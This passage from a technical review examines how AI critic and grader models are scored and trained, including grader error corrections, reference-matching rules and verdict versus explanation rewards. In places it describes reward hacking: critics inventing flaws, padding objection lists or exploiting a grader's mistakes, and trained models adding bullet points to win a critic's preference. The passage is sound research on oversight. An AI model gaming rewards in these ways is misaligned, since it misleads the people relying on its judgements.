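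Two models can also make the same mistakes. If both pass any complaint that mentions a buffer whenever the real flaw involves one, they would agree in passing the critic that invented a missing length check, and both would be wrong. Only a comparison with something other than a similar model can reveal such shared mistakes.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, checked a model's labels against a second model's and a person's. The first model listed the reasons given in each of a large set of explanations, and a program used the list to decide whether the explanation passed a test. The second model listed the reasons for a sample of the explanations and largely agreed with the first. A person then labeled 200 explanations. Eight passed only with the first model's list and one only with the person's, so nearly all the model's errors that changed a result made the explanation look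 better than it was. Arunkumar notes that the two models may share errors, and that one human annotator is weaker evidence than several.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

With separate error rates for "match" and "mismatch", a reader can correct a published figure. Lu and colleagues took 200 outputs with each label from the 4,560 in their study. The labels must have been GPT-5's, since nobody had yet coded the outputs by hand. Two researchers coded 40 of the outputs together to settle their guidelines, then coded the other 360 independently. A third researcher settled the disagreements they could not resolve. GPT-5 was wrong, so far as these labels were its own, in 18 of the 200 cases labeled "mismatch" and 3 of the 200 labeled "match".

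GPT-5 found a wrong explanation behind 30.3% of the correct verdicts. If 9% of those decisions were wrong, and 1.5% of the remaining explanations were wrong but passed, the corrected share is

0.303 × 0.91 + 0.697 × 0.015 = 0.286,

or 28.6%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

But this calculation assumes that GPT-5 graded explanations equally well whether the verdict was right or wrong. The researchers sampled from all the outputs, and only 725 of the 2,846 that GPT-5 labeled "mismatch" had a correct verdict. At that rate, about 51 of the 200 sampled mismatches would have a correct verdict. If all 18 errors were among those 51, GPT-5 would have misgraded about 35% of them, and the corrected share would fall to about 21%. If none were, it would rise to 31%. Many of the mismatches with a wrong verdict were easy to grade, because a critic that accepts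 vulnerable code gives no cause to compare. The hard decisions are probably concentrated among the correct verdicts, so 28.6% is more likely to be too high than too low.

GPT-5 was less reliable at identifying what was wrong with an explanation than at judging whether it was wrong. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, such as losing track of how data moves through a program or ignoring a check that disproves the complaint, and an explanation could have more than one. GPT-5's labels had a Jaccard index of 0.73 with the researchers' labels, which is the number of labels both assigned divided by the number that either assigned. The study's counts of each type of failure are therefore less reliable than its count of wrong explanations.

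### Judging without a reference

There is less evidence about graders that work without a reference, and the clearest test concerns a different kind of explanation. Arunkumar studied how language models explain a denied request to the applicant. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which alone would disqualify it. The model's explanation is true but mentions only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be rejected because of the home.

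The rules in these cases are exact, so a program can check whether an explanation gives a true reason and whether acting on it could change the decision. Without seeing the program's results, three language models each rated 2,800 explanations, written by 20 models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. A high total is reasonable because most of the explanations did give a true reason, but the ratings were only weakly related to which ones did. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.54–0.56 at identifying explanations that gave a true reason, and 0.56–0.62 at identifying those that the person could successfully act on.

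A more specific question worked much better for some judges. When asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. All three had been similarly lenient when asked about correctness, and only the exact check showed which of them could answer the more specific question well. Favoritism toward their own explanations doesn't account for the results, since leaving those explanations out changed no AUROC by more than 0.005.

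A judge of critiques could face the same problem. If a critic rejects the circle proof because of the sign error in step 5, its complaint is true, and a judge asked only whether the complaint is correct should pass it. The judge could instead be asked whether the proof would be valid with that sign fixed, but this would expose the missing existence argument only if the judge could find the gap. Finding it is probably much harder than applying a short list of housing rules that the judge has been given, so the AUROC scores for denied requests can't be taken as estimates for proofs or programs.

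Some benchmarks directly test how well models judge critiques. *CriticEval* tests models on evaluating the quality of feedback, as well as on writing feedback, comparing responses and revising them, across nine domains, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Scores on evaluating feedback are more relevant to judging critiques than a grader's agreement with experts when the grader is given the answer.

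### References with errors known in advance

A matching grader also depends on the quality of its references. *FindTheFlaws* offers a partial remedy, with five datasets in which experts have checked sound solutions and recorded the errors in flawed ones:

| Dataset | Material | How the errors were recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, each with a sound and a flawed solution | GPT-4 planted an error in each expert solution, and the researchers checked and revised it |
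| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions, each with a sound and a flawed solution | Experts reviewed or rewrote deceptive solutions and recorded the first wrong step |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 model answers to difficult medical exam questions | Two clinicians evaluated each answer |
| Python650 | 648 programs, each with one argument that it works and one that it doesn't | Two programmers reviewed each argument |
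| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Two or three experts reviewed every sentence |

The location of a planted error is known from the start. Having several reviewers helps with errors that arise naturally, but the work is slow. Clinicians in the study by Recchia and colleagues reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the 319 questions from their main results because neither clinician chose the official answer.

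The CELS reviews give an idea of how much a single expert would miss. At least two reviewers objected to 1,896 of the 4,843 sentences, and only one objected to another 890, nearly a third of all the sentences that drew an objection. Some of those lone objections were surely mistaken, but others probably identified real flaws that the other reviewers overlooked. A critic that named one of these flaws could be marked wrong if the reference came from an expert who had missed it. Recchia and colleagues label the 890 sentences "ambiguous" and leave them out of the scoring, which makes the references more reliable but probably also removes some of the subtlest flaws.

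The audit of GPT-5's reports in the vulnerability study suggests that the causes recorded in the reference are very likely right, but it can't rule out other flaws in the same programs, so the reference may be incomplete.

### Several ways to describe one flaw

One program in Python650 is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It sorts the heights and skips any that equals the one before it, so it prints only two heights if two of the top three mountains are tied. One critic blames an "unnecessary check for duplicate values". A programmer who reviewed this argument called it "somewhat correct" but wanted it to mention the `continue` statement that skips a height. Another critic could instead report that the program prints too few heights when there is a tie. All three descriptions identify the same flaw, but a grader that required similar wording would wrongly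 treat them as different.

This example also helps explain why the programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. A reviewer might object to vague wording as well as to a false claim, so the 323 may include arguments whose explanations weren't wrong.

Grading a second expert's explanations in the same way as a model's shows how strict the matching is. Recchia and colleagues did this for several datasets, using a version of Claude Sonnet as the grader. The last column of the table follows from their published rates:

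| Material | Flawed items rejected by the second expert (%) | Explanation matched the reference (%) | Correct rejections without a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments about programs | 91.6 | 59.6 | 35 |
| Sentences about law | 81.6 | 58.7 | 28 |
| Sentences about surgery | 89.7 | 84.6 | 6 |
| Sentences about Lojban | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |

For surgery, the "second expert" is the majority view of three clinicians, and the figures cover only 39 flawed sentences.

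Human programmers appear to give the wrong explanation for about a third of their correct rejections of arguments about programs. Some of them probably misunderstood the argument. But an argument can contain several mistakes, and two competent people may comment on different ones. The grader's instructions also required both explanations to mention the same errors explicitly. A 30% mismatch rate for a model is much less alarming if experts score about the same under the same rule. The vulnerability study and *R-Align* don't include a comparison with experts, so their rates are hard to interpret.

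The low rates for surgery and Lojban suggest that explanations match more reliably when each is about a single sentence. These rates don't show that experts rarely disagree, because the scoring leaves out the ambiguous sentences.

Ambiguity could account for part of the models' results on the science questions too. The published rates imply that, across the five tested models, 29–54% of correct rejections had an explanation that didn't match the expert's. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown the sound and flawed solutions side by side, with their labels, and asked to describe the first error, its answer still differed from the expert's in 26% of cases. Recchia and colleagues point out that people can reasonably disagree about whether a misleading but technically true statement counts as an error.

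In the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. The best one matched the reference for 76.8% of the flawed arguments about programs, compared with 59.6% for the second programmer. The model may have been more thorough, or the grader may have favored its way of describing errors, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

### Critics that list many objections

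A critic can improve its chances of matching the reference by raising more objections. If each of *k* objections has an independent probability *q* of matching the recorded flaw, the probability that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 0.1, a single objection matches 10% of the time, a list of five 41% and a list of ten 65%. The longer list doesn't show a better understanding of the work, and a reader would have to sort the one real flaw from nine false ones.

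Grading rules differ on critiques that list extra objections. CORRECT ignores the extra objections, VerifierBench deducts credit for false ones, and Rationale Consistency counts only the top five. Graders following the *FindTheFlaws* instructions check whether both explanations mention the same errors, but have no rule for additional ones, so one grader could fail a critique for a single extra objection while another could pass a critique that lists ten.

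When the reference is incomplete, penalising every extra objection lowers a critic's score as much for good objections the expert left out as for invented ones. The training rule of Wang, Wang and colleagues has the same problem. To tell the good objections from the invented ones, someone has to check, without a reference, whether the unmatched objections are true, and there is less evidence that graders are reliable at this.

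Comparing explanations with random lists can at least show how much of a score comes from length. Arunkumar's measure of whether acting on an explanation could work also favors long lists, because an explanation that cites every fact the person could change always passes if any change could help. Arunkumar therefore compared each model's explanations with the same number of facts chosen at random from the same case. Gemma-4-31B beat the random choice by 70 percentage points, but Mistral-Nemo-12B beat it by only 4, which could be due to chance.

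A similar control would work for critiques of proofs and programs. A grader could compare each critique with the recorded flaw of a different but similar item, such as another program with a buffer error. Any matches would come from chance or from complaints vague enough to fit almost anything.

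## Training critics on verdicts and on explanations

Developers can use the same scores to train a critic, and the choice of score affects what the critic learns to write. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same work, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes critiques like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a critic writes two critiques of the razor solution, one about the free pack and one about the coupon. Both reject the solution, so if the reward depends only on the verdict, each gets one point and the update makes both kinds of critique more likely. If false complaints are easier to produce than true ones, training can even shift the critic towards them.

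### The reward in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, published in November 2025, describes a model that writes and checks proofs. To train the checking, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The critic lists the issues it finds in a proof and then gives its own score. If the mathematician's score is *s* and the critic's is *s*′, then

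score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

The researchers multiplied this by a format reward, which is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. They recognised that this reward ignores whether the listed issues are real, and changed it in three steps:

1. Mathematicians graded a sample of the critic's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades.
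3. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade: reward = format × score × meta.

The grading rules give a critique 0 if all its complaints are false and 0.5 if only some are. If every complaint is true, the critique gets 1, or 0.5 if the score it assigns doesn't fit the complaints or its wording is inaccurate. The next table applies these rules to the circle proof, which deserves a score of 0 because it never shows that a shortest curve exists.

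| Critique | Score given | Score reward | Meta reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing existence argument | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names it and also invents a flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only the harmless sign error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row reflects a rule that the meta-verifier must treat a critique with no complaints as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta reward therefore penalises false complaints, and the score reward penalises missed flaws.

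On proofs held back from training, the average meta grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted the mathematicians' scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier that graded these critiques had also supplied the reward in training. The critic may have learned to make fewer false complaints, or to make false complaints that this meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians' grades for critiques from before and after the change would help show which happened, but the paper gives only the meta-verifier's grades.

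Some indirect evidence suggests that the critiques were good. Mathematicians evaluated the finished system's best proofs for three competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems. When the system failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the real issues in its own proof. However, without a version trained on scores alone for comparison, we can't tell how much the meta-verifier contributed.

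In the last two rounds of training, the meta-verifier also helped to label new proofs, replacing mathematicians' scores. The critic assessed each proof several times, and a critique counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed its complaints. The proof got the lowest score that any critique had given, provided enough confirmed critiques agreed on that score. If no critique contained a legitimate complaint, the proof got 1. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the meta-verifier accepts a false complaint, a sound proof may get a low score, and the score reward will then teach the critic to reject it.

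### Preference critics trained both ways

Lai and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to compare pairs of responses, using the same data and settings each time. One version of each model earned a point for every correct preference. The other earned it only if the explanation also matched a reference. These are the results on HelpSteer3, in percentages:

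| Model | Reward in training | Accuracy | Correct preferences with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No further training | 72.9 | 45.8 |
| | Verdict | 72.9 | 44.6 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | No further training | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| | Verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Verdict-only training made the 14B model's verdicts slightly more accurate but its explanations wrong more often. Per 100 comparisons, the model got 1.4 more verdicts right, but 4.4 fewer verdicts were both right and correctly explained. The share of wrong explanations also rose by about 9 percentage points on each of the two other benchmarks. At 8B, verdict-only training changed that share by no more than about 2 points on any of the three benchmarks, so it doesn't always make explanations worse. Each figure appears to come from a single training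 run, and chance could explain part of the difference between the two sizes.

Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the grader in training, because Gemini-3-Pro would have cost too much, and used Gemini-3-Pro to grade the final test. A critic that had learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b's mistakes would benefit less from doing so in the test. But Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations for both stages, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write explanations like Gemini's.

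Wang, Liu and colleagues used references closer to what people wrote. Their reward is also a product, of 1 or 0 for the verdict and a score for the critic's list of reasons. The list score is the average precision:

list score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human points).

The precision at a given reason is the share of matches among the reasons up to and including it. Suppose the human made four points and the critic matches three of them. If the three matches come first in its list, it scores (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If two useless reasons come before them, it scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. Useless reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, and the limit of five reasons applied only in testing, so this reward does little to discourage padding.

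Rationale Consistency is the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. For one model, verdict-only training lowered it from 25% to 21%, while training with the product raised it to 37%. On creative writing, where a different group of people had written the comments, it was 24% before training, 17% after training with the verdict reward and 25% after training with the product. Training with the product therefore gave almost no gain over the untrained model on unfamiliar material, but it still prevented the decline seen with the verdict reward.

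The two critics earned nearly the same verdict rewards throughout training, so the verdicts alone would not have revealed the difference. DeepSeek-R1 classified their reasons by type. Under verdict-only training, the share rose from 18% to 62% for reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other. With the product, the share was 0.05%. That drop may partly reflect the matching rule, which gives no credit for generic remarks, so a critic would learn to leave out general praise.

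Verdict accuracy is better evidence, because a benchmark's labels don't depend on the explanation grader. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, Qwen3-14B scored 70.0% after verdict-only training and 79.1% after training with the product. A larger Qwen model scored 75.7% and 82.0%. Rewarding explanations seems to have also improved these critics' verdicts. Lai and colleagues found less consistent gains in accuracy. At 14B, their joint reward beat the verdict reward by 3.9 points on RewardBench2 but made no difference on PPE-Preference.

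### Critics of proofs and programs

Kong and colleagues trained a critic to grade the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert annotations, and used the four-level credit from VerifierBench as the reward. They tested several versions on 94 proofs held back from training. The scores below measure only verdicts. From the fourth row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

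| Version | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Verdict and explanation reward | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accepted only if eight checks all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Verdict-only training helped this critic find more flaws, not just object more often. By the guessing formula, the share of flaws it found rose from 36% to 50%, and the explanation reward raised that to 58%. The evidence for the second increase is weak because, if about half of the 94 proofs were flawed, the 4.8-point gap in the rejection rate is about two proofs. The ablation results also don't show whether the explanations improved.

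The largest gain came from balancing the training data. The experts had mostly annotated flawed proofs, so a critic trained on them gets more reward by rejecting too many proofs. Kong and colleagues had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added the repaired proofs to the data as sound examples. This raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the explanation reward.

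Lu and colleagues trained a critic for security flaws, called DAGVUL, which has to state which earlier steps each step of its reasoning depends on. The reward depends on whether this chain of steps is complete and the conclusion is correct. When the prompt named the type of weakness, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 78.9 with the explanation required, compared with 76.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across their tests, DAGVUL's F1 averaged 13.3% higher than that of other training and retrieval methods.

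A complete chain can still contain a false step. In the `sprintf` report, a critic could correctly link every step to the one before and still blame the wrong line. Lu and colleagues attribute their results to the combination of structured reasoning and specialised training data, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

### Multiplying rewards or adding them

If the reward is the verdict score multiplied by the explanation score, a false explanation cancels the reward for a correct verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus for the explanation. Their critic receives 0 for a wrong preference, 1 for a correct one, and 1 + *λ* if its explanation also matches the human's, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. VerifierBench similarly gives half credit for a correct rejection with a false reason.

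The choice affects what a critic should do when it has checked a proof and found nothing wrong. Suppose it still thinks the proof is flawed with probability *p*. If it accepts, it earns 1 when the proof is sound, or 1 − *p* on average. If it rejects with an invented flaw, it earns *c* when the proof is flawed, or *p* × *c* on average, where *c* is the credit for a correct rejection with a false explanation. Inventing a flaw pays when

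*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

With a verdict-only reward, *c* = 1 and the threshold is one half. With half credit, the threshold rises to two thirds. With a product reward, *c* = 0 and inventing a flaw never increases the expected reward. The drawback is that a critic that correctly detects a flaw but can't explain it should also accept the proof. A developer who only wants to filter out bad proofs might prefer to keep those rejections.

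A critic that compares two responses always has to choose one, so it can't avoid guessing in this way. The reward still affects which guesses training strengthens. Several of these studies compare each critique's reward with the average for a group of critiques of the same item, then train the critic to make the above-average ones more likely. Suppose one critique in a group of four has the right verdict and explanation, another has the right verdict by luck, and two have the wrong verdict.

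| Reward | Right verdict and explanation | Lucky verdict | Each wrong verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum, with *λ* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lucky critique scores below average with the product but above average with the sum, so training with the sum strengthens it. The sum has an advantage when good explanations are rare. If none of the four explanations is right, the product gives every critique 0 and the critic learns nothing from the group. With the sum, the critic still learns to prefer the correct verdict, though training also strengthens the false explanations.

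Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded explanations only when the verdict was correct. They report an average accuracy of 64.8% over seven test sets with this condition, 62.8% without it, and 61.6% with no reward for explanations. However, the seven scores they list for the full method average only 63.4%. By that average, rewarding explanations added about 1.9 points, of which the condition accounted for 0.6.

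Dropping the verdict from the reward is a mistake. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a critic only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Rewards for explanations can also go wrong in ways that neither multiplying nor adding prevents. In long training runs, the critic of Wang, Wang and colleagues learned to repeat the same criticism. Its explanation reward rose while its verdicts got worse, so the researchers told the grader to look for repetition. Rewarding explanations only for pairs with human comments, and verdicts alone for the rest, worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone throughout. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the explanation reward for pairs without comments. They had to keep training it alongside the critic, because a fixed version became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

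*DeepSeekMath-V2* both multiplies and adds. When its model writes a proof and then critiques it, the reward is

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward × meta reward).

A model that writes a worthless proof but correctly explains why it fails earns a reward of 0.24. If it claims that the proof is correct, it earns nothing. Adding the rewards for the proof and the critique makes sense because they are separate pieces of work, and an honest critique of a failed proof is useful. Within the critique, the researchers still multiply the reward for the score by the reward for the explanation, so a correct score earns no credit if the explanation is false.

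### What happens to the models that critics train

Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two critics with nearly equal accuracy, to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the critic compared the copy's response with a fixed one from another model. The copy earned a reward of 1 if the critic preferred its response and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily with both critics. On independent tests, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

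Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's wrong explanations, which are much more common than Qwen3-14B's. But the model in training receives only the reward that follows from the verdict, not the explanation. A wrong explanation can therefore matter only as a sign of what the verdicts depend on. If a critic prefers bullet points, it will often be right on a benchmark where the better responses happen to use them. A model trained with this critic can earn rewards by adding bullet points to bad responses, and this problem would not show up in the critic's benchmark accuracy.

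This account is plausible, but the two critics differ in other ways. RRM-32B is more than twice as large and had different training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model it trained. Lai and colleagues' own critics allow a fairer comparison, because each set of three starts from the same model. The last column shows the trained model's average score over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and general ability, which was 53.9 before this training.

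| Critic | Reward used to train the critic | Critic's joint score on HelpSteer3 | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No further training | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| | Verdict | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | No further training | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| | Verdict | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The 8B results are the best evidence that explanations matter. The two trained critics were almost equally accurate on all three benchmarks, but the one rewarded for explanations produced a model that scored 2.1 points higher. At 14B, the critic rewarded for explanations was also more accurate on two of the benchmarks, so its advantage may come partly from better verdicts. Another 14B result is evidence against explanations mattering. Verdict-only training made the critic's explanations clearly worse, but the model trained with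 that critic did no worse than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues also report that the joint score predicts the trained model's performance far better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the correlations are 0.95 for the joint score and 0.37 for accuracy, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. They don't say how many critics they included, but the published correlations fit the six in the table plus RRM-32B, with an average of about 54.8 for the model trained with RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, so most of the gap comes from that one critic. The joint score still predicts better, both here and on the other two benchmarks, but with only six or seven critics, all from one study, even the smaller difference is uncertain.

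Two other studies found an advantage for critics rewarded for explanations. Both used Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares responses to difficult prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues used two critics to train copies of the same model. On creative writing, the copy trained with the verdict-only critic scored 62.0%, and the one trained with the product-rewarded critic scored 69.1%. On other hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared their two trained models head to head. The model whose critic had learned from explanations won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judges. Its lead ranged from about 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under 6 with two of the others.

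Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations more directly by giving each critic's comments to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which revised responses from a smaller model. They told Gemini to make only the changes the comments called for. In a coding test, 82.3% of the revised programs were correct with comments from the verdict-only critic, compared with 87.2% with those from the critic rewarded for explanations. On competition mathematics, the figures were 67.0% and 68.4%.
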